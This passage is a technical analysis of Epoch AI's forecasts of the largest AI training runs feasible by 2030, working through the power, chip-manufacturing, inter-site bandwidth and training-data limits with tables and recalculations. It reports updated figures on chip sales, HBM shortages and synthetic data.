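| Left for AI | 12 GW | 34 GW | 134 GW |
| One run, at 26% | 3 GW | 9 GW | 35 GW |

Between the first column and the last, the total grows by a factor of 2.7, but the part left for AI grows by a factor of 11, from 12 GW to 134 GW. One run's share of that part ranges from 16% to 40%, so the run would have about 2 GW at the low end and 54 GW at the high end. Most of the interval of 2 to 45 GW therefore comes from two inputs, the growth of the total and the share that one run gets.

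Forecasts of growth in non-AI use ranged from 8% to 11%, and the 34 GW estimate for AI assumes 8%. At 11%, with the total still growing 15%, AI would get 23 GW. If the total grew only 10% while non-AI use grew 11%, AI would end up with less than it had in 2023. To rule out that absurd result, Epoch AI's model caps the growth rate of non-AI use at that of the total.

Uncertainty about the starting capacity, by contrast, has little effect on the estimate. If the starting total had been 33 GW or 50 GW instead of 40 GW, with AI's 3 GW unchanged, AI would get 29 GW or 41 GW, respectively, in 2030.

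The subtraction also assumes that cloud companies' other services get power before AI does. Epoch AI noted that the companies could limit those services if AI proved more profitable, which would leave more than 30 GW for AI.

Later estimates suggest that AI will get more than that anyway. EPRI assumed 5 GW of AI capacity in the United States in 2025, which is about where the 2024 path of 47% a year would have put it. The difference lies in what comes next. EPRI projected worldwide AI capacity to 2030 in four ways and assumed that half of it would be American:

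| What the projection extends | Growth a year | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI chips, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 60 GW |
| Aggressive growth in chip production | 70% | 70 GW |
| Recent growth in investment by large cloud companies | 40% | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's slower investment forecast | 5% | 30 GW |

The two investment rows show growth in spending, not capacity. Only the most cautious projection, an increase of 5% a year, agrees with Epoch AI's 30 GW, and it now looks too low. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its level before the AI boom.

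EPRI concluded from four projections that American AI capacity could exceed 50 GW by 2030. The projections are not fully independent. All four are based on chips and money, without accounting for whether enough electricity will be available, and the one for chip production uses the growth rate from Epoch AI's 2024 paper. However, the assumption that half the capacity is American may be too low, since the American share was 75% in one data set of large AI clusters.

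Forecasts for all data centres have also risen. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, expected 74 to 132 GW of capacity in 2028, according to EPRI's table, though an accompanying note converts the same forecast to 45 to 90 GW. Epoch AI's central path reaches 70 GW that year. The 15% growth rate and the 30 GW for AI both look low. No comparable evidence has settled whether the 8% figure for non-AI use is right.

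A low estimate of AI capacity and a high estimate of a single run's share of it partly cancel out. If AI capacity is 50 GW, a run with a 26% share would get 13 GW. If only a third of a developer's hardware goes to training, the share is 11% and the run would get 5.5 GW. Epoch AI's figure of 8 GW is between the two, and 5.5 GW is still close to what a run of 2e29 FLOP needs.

### Linking the sites

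A training run can use power from several regions only if data centres in those regions can train one model together. Each site can process its own part of a batch, and the sites then exchange the resulting changes to the model before starting the next batch. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way across multiple data centres, and the lead developer of Gemini later said that a successor's training had covered several metropolitan areas. Google has also reportedly built clusters with sites 15 to 50 miles apart.

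Distance sets a minimum time for each exchange between data centres. Epoch AI imagined a deliberately long fibre loop, 11,000 km through all the major American data-centre hubs. Light in fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round, and each exchange needs two rounds, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run has time for about 240 million exchanges. At 60 million tokens per batch, the run could process 1.4e16 tokens, which under the Chinchilla rule corresponds to about 6e31 FLOP. That is 300 times the headline figure, so distance does not limit the run.

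Bandwidth, the amount of data the links carry per second, is a tighter constraint. For a model of N parameters, at 8 bits each, an exchange takes

time = 2 × 8N / bandwidth + 110 milliseconds

A single 2024 network switch handles 51.2 terabits per second. At that rate, each exchange would take about 5 seconds for a model with 16 trillion parameters, and a 300-day run could reach only 3e28 FLOP.

A link between sites can use many switches in parallel, and switches improve 1.4x to 1.6x a year. Epoch AI assumed 8 to 32 switches between each pair of sites, in line with a network Google had already built, and estimated a bandwidth of 4 to 20 petabits (4,000 to 20,000 terabits) per second by 2030. That would allow training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

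A run of 2e29 FLOP needs less bandwidth than the range Epoch AI gives. To finish in nine months, it must complete each update in about 1.7 seconds. If the data exchange could take up all of that time, 0.4 petabits per second would be enough, a tenth of the low end of the range. A two-month run would need about 2.4 petabits per second, still below the low end.

Fibre is also cheap compared with chips. A 6,000 km transatlantic cable with a capacity of 200 terabits per second cost $165 million, while the chips for such a run would cost hundreds of billions. Undersea cables are an imperfect guide to prices on land, but the gap is wide enough that Epoch AI expected power to be much harder to obtain than fibre. This calculation leaves out other drawbacks of distributed training. EPRI notes that delays between distant sites make training less efficient, which may be one reason companies keep planning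 enormous single campuses.

### Why the supply stops at the forecasts

The estimate of 2 to 45 GW assumes that the power supply will grow as utilities and analysts forecast. By Epoch AI's own figures, a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars could afford new power stations instead of relying on that growth.

Epoch AI's example is a gas plant that captures 95% of its carbon dioxide. It costs about $2,500 per kilowatt to build, compared with $900 without the capture equipment. An H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts, so its share of the plant costs around $4,000. Epoch AI doubled the plant's running cost to allow for a generous profit, which gave an electricity price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice what data centres were paying. At that price, nine months of electricity for the H100 costs about $2,000. The total of $6,000 is 20% of the chip's $30,000 price.

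Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030, because chips were improving faster in performance per dollar than in performance per watt. On its trends, a dollar in 2030 would buy eight times as much computing speed, and each unit of speed would need a quarter of the power, so each dollar of chips would need twice as much electricity. EPRI used newer trends, in which performance improves about 30% a year per dollar and 40% a year per watt, and concluded that power per dollar of chips would stay roughly constant. The cost of power would then stay near 20%, so Epoch AI's 40% now looks high, though power would be less than half of the total cost in either case.

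The United States has built power plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, and a gas or solar plant can take less than two years to build. Epoch AI thought that a developer willing to pay, and to plan three to five years ahead, could get much more power than the forecasts indicated, and that the effort would be unprecedented only beyond about 100 GW.

It nevertheless left this extra supply out, because money does not remove the other obstacles quickly. Most of them are in the grid:

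- A new transmission line typically takes about 10 years and often meets political opposition.
- A new power plant waits an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid.
- Transformers can take up to two years to arrive.

The connection queue contained 1,480 GW of projects, more than the country's total generating capacity, but this figure is hard to interpret because developers withdraw most projects before completion. Outbidding other customers for power is also difficult, because state commissions oversee what utilities charge.

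Permits for power stations, pipelines and transmission lines could cause further delay, although both American parties had shown interest in making them easier to get. People in the industry disagreed about which energy source to use. NextEra's chief executive saw pipelines as an obstacle for gas and preferred renewables, while a former energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, thought data centres would have to rely heavily on fossil fuels. New nuclear plants were very unlikely to be ready in time, since the most recent American one had taken about 14 years and nobody was building another full-scale one.

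Carbon commitments were another constraint. In 2024 the US government's goal was electricity free of carbon pollution by 2035, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had each pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030. Gas with carbon capture would fit those commitments, but nobody had used it at scale. Coal plants were running at only about 50% of capacity, but coal emits far more carbon than gas. Epoch AI suspected that companies might drop their pledges under enough economic pressure.

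Epoch AI could not tell how far power supply might exceed the forecasts at close to current prices, so it assumed that supply would not exceed them. This is a cautious assumption for an estimate of what is feasible, because the forecasts describe what utilities expect to happen, and those expectations can change quickly. In 2022 Georgia Power announced that it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier. However, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still names energy as one of the bottlenecks that could plausibly slow AI progress before 2030.

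Since 2024, developers have begun to get power in ways the estimate left out. xAI ran gas generators in Memphis while it waited for more grid power, and Meta's Hyperion campus will rely on three new gas plants. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposals of 2025 were for multi-gigawatt AI campuses whose owners intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply. North America accounted for 80% of the power in that year's plans for giant data centres.

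A data center campus with its own power plant avoids the queue for a grid connection and the long wait for transmission lines, though it still needs permits, fuel and equipment. The cap set at the utilities' forecasts therefore looks too low. By how much depends on how many of the proposed plants are running by 2030.

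## The chip manufacturing limit

Chips leave more room for growth than power does. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that by 2030 one developer could use about 100 million H100-equivalents in a single training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. That is 4.5 times the headline figure of 2e29. The 80% interval runs from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

### From wafer to finished chip

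IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from a policy research institute, divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Fabrication happens in a factory called a fab, which builds circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer yields many rectangular pieces called dies. For the H100, about 28 dies per wafer work. The most advanced ("leading-edge") wafers in 2024 came from processes labelled 5 nm and 3 nm (smaller numbers mean newer processes). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of these wafers.

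The logic die does the calculations and needs a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes HBM as memory dies stacked on a control die and wired together vertically, typically eight layers high. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. TSMC's packaging process, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), joins the logic die to the memory by setting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

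In 2024, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips. Two million H100s, the top of the forecast for that year, needed only about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's annual 5 nm output. Most leading-edge wafers went into phones, PCs and other products, so an AI chip designer that needed more could outbid other buyers.

AI chips already use nearly all of the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so little can be diverted from other products. More packaging requires new plants, which need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. TSMC was packaging 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 and planned to reach 33,000 to 35,000 a year later. A plant it opened in 2023 could eventually package as many as 83,000 more a month. Memory makers expected to produce two to three times as much HBM in 2024 as in 2023, but largely by converting production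 lines from ordinary memory, and they had already sold nearly all their output until 2026.

### How fast production could grow

Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30% to 100% annually. The range comes from recent expansions of CoWoS capacity, and several company forecasts fall within it:

| Forecast | Growth a year | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, AI servers, over five years | 50% | Demand |
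| AMD, data-centre chips, to 2027 | 70% | Sales |
| TSMC, packaging, to 2026 | 60% | Capacity |
| SK Hynix, HBM, medium to long term | 60% | Demand, probably as revenue |
| An analyst firm, HBM, 2023 to 2028 | 45% | Production volume |

Revenue grows faster than the number of chips when prices rise. TSMC's operating margin had been increasing by five percentage points a year, and investors expected price rises to continue. Epoch AI therefore converted revenue growth figures of 50% for TSMC and 70% for AMD into chip growth of about 35% and 60%. The formula in its footnote subtracts the yearly rise in margin from revenue growth, which would give 45% and 65%. Dividing out a price rise of about 10% a year gives 36% and 55%, closer to the published figures. All of these values are inside the range, so the discrepancy has little effect.

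None of the forecasts supports the top of the range. Growth of 100% a year would require TSMC to keep expanding at its recent pace for six years.

New chips are also faster than old ones. Epoch AI assumed that speed per chip would grow 44% a year, which doubles it in each two-year Nvidia generation and multiplies it by nine in six years. Combining this with growth in the number of chips gives the growth in computing power sold each year:

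1.3 × 1.44 ≈ 1.9 at the low end, and 2 × 1.44 ≈ 2.9 at the high end.

Some evidence suggests that 44% is too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers had grown 1.6x a year. However, those systems get the best chips first, whereas the model's input should be an average across all chips sold.

A more serious problem is that some of the growth in speed comes from using more silicon per chip. Nvidia's B200, for example, combines two logic dies in one package. The 30% to 100% range is for growth in the number of fixed-size dies TSMC can package, and Epoch AI noted that the number of chips might not grow as fast. But the model multiplies this growth by the improvement in the speed of a whole chip, so it counts the second die twice. The projection is therefore too high to the extent that chips become faster by using more silicon.

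### The wafer cap

Wafer production limits how many chips can be made, so Epoch AI capped its chip estimate accordingly. It put leading-edge output in early 2024 at 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month, with a central estimate of 180,000, and assumed that output would grow 5% to 20% a year.

TSMC's total wafer capacity grew 8% a year between 2014 and 2023, while its capital spending grew 15% a year. If spending instead grew 50% a year, to match the demand TSMC expected from AI servers, wafer capacity would grow 27% a year at the same ratio. The assumed range therefore allows for faster investment than in the past, but not for the whole industry to expand as quickly as AI.

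This adds up to 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. Epoch AI expected about 20% of them, or 2 to 7.4 million, to go to data-centre chips. That is enough for roughly 56 to 207 million H100-sized dies.

A projection that starts with 2 million H100s in 2024 and grows 50% a year needs about 64 million dies, from 2.3 million wafers, by the end of 2030. This is near the bottom of the allowed range. Doubling production every year would require 254 million dies, which is above the top of the range. The cap therefore mainly limits the fastest-growing projections, and Epoch AI reports that it has no significant effect by 2030.

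### The two figures of 100 million

Epoch AI's model adds each year's chip production to the existing stock. Epoch AI calculated that by 2030 the world's AI chips could perform 2e30 to 4e31 FLOP in a year. At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 2.5e22 FLOP a year, so the world would have 80 million to 1.6 billion H100-equivalents. The central estimate is that one training run could get 26% of these, or about 20 million to 400 million, which matches the published range.

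The projection that starts with 2 million H100s also comes close to the median. If the number of chips made grows 50% a year and the speed of each chip grows 44% a year, production from 2024 to 2030 would total about 377 million H100-equivalents, and the 26% share for one run would be 98 million. More than half of that total would be made in 2030, too late for a run early in the year. Counting only production to the end of 2029, one run would have about 45 million, still more than twice what the headline figure requires.

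The published median also implies a training time:

9e29 / (1e8 × 2e15 × 0.4) = 1.1e7 seconds

That is about 130 days, or a little over four months, which is near the middle of the assumed range of two to nine months. In six months, the same chips would perform about 1.3e30 FLOP.

Epoch AI uses the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents for two different quantities. In the median projection, it is the number a single developer has for its training run, out of a world stock of almost 400 million. It is also close to the number the whole industry would have to produce for an on-trend run of 2e29 FLOP, which needs "almost 20M" H100-equivalents, if one developer can get at most about 20% of total production.

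Someone who mistook the median of 100 million for the world total, and gave one run 26% of it, would get 2.3e29 FLOP in 130 days. That is close to the headline figure but only about a quarter of the chip limit's median.

To go from 2 million H100s in 2024 to an annual output of 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the industry would need to grow 1.9x a year, which is about the low end of the model's projection.

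### If TSMC made nothing else

To get an upper bound, Epoch AI supposed that TSMC would devote all its capacity at 5 nm and below to AI chips from 2024 until 2030. A single training run could then reach 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. This scenario assumes enough packaging and memory for all the dies, and would leave no leading-edge wafers for phones or PCs.

The limit rises tenfold at the low end, from 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP, but only fourfold at the high end, from 5e30 to 2e31 FLOP. Epoch AI's description of the gain as an order of magnitude therefore fits only the low end. The high-end cases already assume that AI takes a large part of the available wafers, so fewer are left to switch to AI.

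Apple took about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2023, so one buyer can dominate a leading-edge process. AI chips have high profit margins, so Nvidia could probably outbid Apple and Qualcomm for wafers. Epoch AI considered this plausible but left it out of its main projection.

Although Epoch AI expected power to run short first, it thought chip production might be harder to expand. Many companies can build power plants, but only a handful control chip production. Nvidia's competitors depend on the same manufacturers, so switching to another designer does little to avoid a shortage. There was also little packaging capacity left to divert from other products. New fabs need a lot of capital and highly specialised workers, and companies can't get those workers at short notice even if they have the money.

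TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity faster than it planned. According to Epoch AI, capacity reached 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC's 60% growth target would have brought it to about 54,000 by the end of 2025. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, capacity grew about 2.2x a year, faster than the highest rate Epoch AI had assumed for AI chip production.

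### Sales since the estimate

Sales in 2024 were higher than the forecast of up to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s (the H200 is a version of the same chip with more memory). All the large designers together sold AI chips equivalent to about 3.4 million H100s in the first nine months of the year.

Sales from 2022 to September 2024 totaled about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a total of more than 15 million, apparently through the end of 2025. The projection that starts with 2 million H100s and reproduces the median would have reached only 8 to 10 million by then, including the chips that existed at the start of 2024.

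On 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. This also fits the projection, falling in the upper half of its range of 1.9x to 2.9x. If chip speed grew 44% a year, the number of chips sold would have grown about 74% a year.

If packaging capacity grew 2.2x a year and computing power 2.5x, computing power per packaged wafer grew only about 14% a year. This figure is rough because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity and the two periods don't quite match. Still, it is far below 44%, as expected if much of the improvement in chips comes from putting more silicon in each package. The model's total growth has been about right so far because packaging expanded faster than expected and computing power per wafer probably grew more slowly.

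Growth was roughly 6x in 2023, when H100 sales rose sharply. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has continued to slow since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

Google's chips had no such pause. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, which matches the high end of forecasts for Nvidia's H100 shipments in all of 2024.

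These are estimates based on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals extend from the central figure by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least. The estimates count chips when they are delivered, which can be some time before they are running in a data centre.

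### Memory, then wafers

The bottleneck has moved from packaging to memory since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four companies used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. The packaging shortage eased as TSMC expanded.

American export controls closed off the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory, which freed some of the supply. But demand from the four American chip designers grew quickly enough to absorb nearly all of it in the second half of 2025, partly because each new chip needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200, so memory production has to grow faster than the number of chips.

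The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Memory made up 63% of component spending by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Micron's estimates of the whole HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, imply growth of 94%. That is well above SK Hynix's forecast of 60%, though some of the growth may come from higher prices.

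By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI wrote that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines they need. Even these buyers couldn't get more memory quickly, which supports the 2024 argument that chip production is hard to expand. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply.

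Leading-edge wafers may be the next bottleneck. The four designers used roughly 400,000 of them in 2025, or about 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million that Epoch AI estimates the world produced. Total production was within the range assumed in 2024, but AI chips used several times as many wafers as the roughly 110,000 projected for 2025 in the scenario that starts with 2 million H100s. Epoch AI now expects leading-edge wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips move to the 3 nm process.

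The wafer cap could therefore limit growth in computing power. If wafer production grows 20% a year from its 2025 level and AI never gets more than 20% of it, the number of wafers for AI chips can grow only 33% a year until 2030. With speed growing 44% a year, the computing power sold would grow 1.9x a year. If computing power per wafer grew only 14% a year, that growth would be 1.5x a year.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a 130-day run at the start of 2030. It starts from a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Steady growth of 2.5x a year would imply that 9 million of them were sold that year. The last column uses the 11% share that results if only a third of a developer's chips go to training.

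| Growth in computing power sold | World stock at end of 2029, H100-equivalents | Run with 26% of the stock | Run with 11% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year, the pace since 2024 | 590 million | 1.4e30 FLOP | 5.8e29 FLOP |
| 1.9x a year | 240 million | 5.7e29 FLOP | 2.4e29 FLOP |
| 1.5x a year | 125 million | 2.9e29 FLOP | 1.2e29 FLOP |

At the current pace of growth, Epoch AI's 2024 median estimate of 9e29 FLOP looks slightly low. Chip supply would prevent a run of 2e29 FLOP only if growth slowed sharply and developers used most of their chips for other work. Even then, AI companies could try to outbid phone makers for more than 20% of the wafers, but they would still need enough memory for the additional chips.

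## The data limit

Power and chips determine how much computation a developer can carry out, but a larger training run also needs more data, and people have produced a limited amount. Epoch AI estimated that the text, images and video available in 2030 would allow training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The high end of this range is more than 3,000 times the low end, compared with 100 times for power, 50 times for chips and about 30 times for latency.

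Much of that width comes from converting tokens into compute. Under the Chinchilla rule N = D/20, so C = 6ND becomes 0.3D², and the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web allow 7.5e28 FLOP. Twice as much data would allow four times as much compute, because the model grows along with the dataset. Epoch AI put the data available in 2030 at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion), and squaring turns that 50-fold range into a 2,500-fold range in compute.

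The largest known training datasets in mid-2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, compared with the 820 trillion that a run of 2e29 FLOP needs.

### The stock of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI study updated in 2024, is the source of the method for counting text. Its main figure is for the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, and it uses Google's index as a proxy. The researchers estimated the size of the index from word frequencies. If a word appears in a known share of web pages, the number of results Google reports for it indicates how many pages there are in total. From 100 such words, they got a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

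The indexed web has about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the total is about 440 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each input, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Epoch AI's estimates of the stock range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, depending on the definition. The low figure counts only text that someone has already collected, as in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The high figure includes private data and is close to the 3,100 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues calculated for the whole web by adding up estimates of the text internet users upload each year. They doubted that much of the private text would be usable, because training on people's posts and messages would gravely violate their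 privacy, the quality is probably lower, and rival companies each hold a part of it. Under the Chinchilla rule, 100 trillion tokens would allow a run of only 3e27 FLOP, while 3,000 trillion would allow 2.7e30.

The stock of text grows slowly. Google's index has stayed roughly the same size for a decade, although that may be because old pages disappear as new ones arrive, or because Google limits the index. The number of internet users grows 2% to 4% a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the text stock grows 0% to 10% a year. Epoch AI used about 7%, which would increase the stock by 50% by 2030, from 500 trillion tokens to 750 trillion. That would be enough for 1.7e29 FLOP, so text alone could nearly support the largest training run Epoch AI considers feasible in 2030.

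However, a developer would discard the worst of this text and train on the rest more than once. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to use. One experiment they relied on got its best results with a tenth of the raw data, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Repetition has diminishing returns. Earlier experiments suggested that it could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size, and the researchers lowered the top of that range to 5 because reaching 15 would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient.

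Epoch AI divided the stock by five to account for quality and multiplied it by five to account for repetition, so its central estimate stayed at 500 trillion tokens. Other values in the ranges for these adjustments can give different totals. If only 10% of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, the stock is equivalent to 150 trillion tokens. If 40% is usable and repetition multiplies its value by five, the stock is equivalent to 1,000 trillion. The compute for these two cases differs by a factor of 44.

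Copyright could also reduce the supply of data, but Epoch AI thought it unlikely to do so by much, since individual authors rarely sue and large publishers can sell licences. OpenAI had already signed several such deals. Any data lost would mainly be books and reputable news, which are among the best sources.

### Images, video and audio

To count images and video together with text, Epoch AI had to convert them to text tokens. It assumed that an image counts as the number of text tokens needed to hold the same amount of information, and estimated that number from software that compresses images into tokens.

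One such program encodes an image as 32 tokens from a dictionary of 2,048 entries. Each token carries 11 bits of information, compared with 16 for a typical text token, so the image is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens, which Epoch AI used as its central value. For the top of the range, Epoch AI used another program, which encodes an image as 256 tokens of 18 bits each, or about 290 text tokens. The bottom of the range, 2 tokens, comes from a study that found a tiny image to be worth two or three words. The range excludes the image-and-text model Chameleon, which uses 1,024 tokens per image, because Epoch AI expected encoding to become more efficient.

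Epoch AI gives a second of video the same range. The low end is roughly the amount of speech that fits into a second. The high end counts each second as a separate image. This is generous, because a second of ordinary video takes up about a tenth as much file space as a high-resolution photo. Epoch AI calls the whole conversion "an extremely rough guess".

YouTube has about 14 billion videos averaging ten minutes each, or nearly 10 trillion seconds of video. People take about a trillion photos a year, so the stock of images is probably also close to 10 trillion. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, the combined 20 trillion would yield 440 trillion tokens. The total would be 40 trillion at 2 tokens each and 5,800 trillion at 290, a 145-fold range that is much wider than the 30-fold range for text.

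Epoch AI describes the gain from images and video inconsistently. It says that together they add roughly 400 trillion tokens, but also that each might contribute as much as text, which would triple the data and allow runs about ten times larger. Adding 440 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion of text less than doubles the data and makes the largest run 3.5 times larger. If the combined stock then grows 50% by 2030, it reaches about 1,400 trillion tokens, enough for 6e29 FLOP. If the data tripled instead, the same growth would allow 1.5e30 FLOP.

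The amount of video outside YouTube is also uncertain. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, which Epoch AI treats as a sign that there isn't much more video elsewhere. Villalobos and colleagues instead divided YouTube's stock by 7%, which gives a total about 14 times as large as that stock. Traffic measures how much people watch, not how much exists, so neither inference is strong.

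Audio matters less because the internet has perhaps 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of unique public audio, mostly podcasts. At just under 100 tokens a second, that is 50 trillion to 100 trillion tokens, and Epoch leaves it out of its model. Protein and genetic databases are even smaller once repeated data is removed.

Counting information also doesn't measure what a model learns from it. A billion holiday photos may teach a model little about mathematics or law. Some experiments found that training on speech and text together improved results, but Epoch AI acknowledged that there was little research on such transfer and that images might be of limited use for reasoning. In 2024, images made up 10% to 40% of the training data for models that handled both text and images. Visual material would have to become the majority of the data to extend the supply significantly.

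### How the range reaches 20 quadrillion

Epoch AI illustrates the high end with an example:

| Step | Assumption | Running total, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | High-end estimate | 2 quadrillion |
| Images and video | 40 trillion images and seconds, at 100 tokens each | 6 quadrillion |
| Growth by 2030 | Stock doubles | 12 quadrillion |
| Quality filtering | Removes 80% | 2.4 quadrillion |
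| Repetition | 10 passes | 24 quadrillion |

Epoch AI reports a total of about 20 quadrillion tokens. In the last step, it counts ten passes over the data as ten times the data, twice the maximum gain that Villalobos and colleagues allowed. With a gain of five, the total would be 12 quadrillion tokens, and the largest run would be 4e31 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated the data limit with a Monte Carlo simulation and published two versions of the resulting interval. Its summary gives 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, and an earlier passage on data gives 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion. Both list the same compute range, 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. Converting tokens to compute gives 4.8e28 to 1.2e32 FLOP for the first version and 6.1e28 to 1.6e32 for the second. Only the second matches the published range after rounding, so the first is probably a rounded form of the second.

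### Synthetic data

AI models can also write training data for other models. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. At that rate, producing the 820 trillion tokens for a run of 2e29 FLOP would take around two decades, but a developer could devote far more compute to the task.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, which is the main reason to think that synthetic data could be good enough. A developer can generate many solutions to a programming problem, run tests on them and keep those that pass. AlphaZero learned board games entirely from games it played against itself. Epoch AI thought that language models might also be able to judge less clear-cut work, such as research papers or stories.

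It also estimated the cost. Suppose that a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a new one with ten times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. The old model's ordinary output wouldn't be good enough to train it. But earlier research by Epoch AI had found that making a model reason step by step, at ten times the usual cost, improved its answers as much as ten times more training compute would. For each token:

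- Generating it takes 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP.
- Training on it takes 6 × √10 × N ≈ 19N FLOP.

Generating synthetic data would take almost as much compute as training on it, so using it would roughly double the compute needed. Generation would probably take more chip time than training, because utilisation is lower when generating text. If generation ran at 10% utilisation and training at 40%, producing the data would take about four times as long as training on it with the same chips. However, a developer could generate the data beforehand and spread the work over other sites.

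Synthetic data would nearly remove the data limit if it worked, but Epoch AI left it out of the estimate because the research was new and the evidence mixed. Nobody had yet shown the method working at scale in the pre-training of a leading model. One risk was model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models become worse or stop improving. Villalobos and colleagues say that mixing in human text reduces this risk. Another risk was that using more compute to generate the data would stop improving it. When the checks are imperfect, generating more candidates also lets more bad ones through, and the benefit usually levels off after a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute.

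Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, was more confident, concluding that data would not run out by 2030, although human-written text might. It noted a widespread belief that the newest leading models made heavy use of synthetic data. That belief is weak evidence, and the report doesn't give the share of pre-training data that was synthetic.

### Sparse models

The most serious objection to the data limit is that it relies on a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, which is a type of sparse model, many parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's compute depends only on the parameters active for each token, but it may need enough data to train all its parameters.

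If r is the best number of tokens per active parameter, the conversion becomes

C = 6D²/r

When r, the number of training tokens per active parameter, is 20, the compute is again 0.3D². If a sparse model has ten times as many total parameters as active ones and needs 20 tokens for each of the total, r is 200 and the same data supports only a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that typical sparse models might exhaust the data with at least ten times less compute, but sets the matter aside because researchers didn't understand the scaling of sparse models well.

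A tenfold reduction could make data a tighter limit than power. The data range would fall to between 6e27 and 2e31 FLOP, putting its low end below the power range's low end of 2e28. The central estimate for text, images and video would fall from 6e29 to 6e28 FLOP, below the 2.4e29 that 8 GW of power would allow in six months.

Vladimir Nesov made this case with measured values in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He used a January 2025 paper's finding that a model using one in eight of its parameters does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and that a model using one in 32 does best with about six times as many. He also replaced the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter with 40, which Meta had found best for its own data when training Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows the effect, using 1,400 trillion tokens as the central estimate for all data in 2030.

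| Tokens per active parameter | Case | Largest run on 500 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Largest run on 1,400 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Tokens needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla rule | 7.5e28 | 6e29 | 820 trillion |
| 40 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e28 | 3e29 | 1,150 trillion |
| 120 | Nesov, one in 8 active | 1.3e28 | 1e29 | 2,000 trillion |
| 200 | Tenfold reduction | 7.5e27 | 6e28 | 2,600 trillion |
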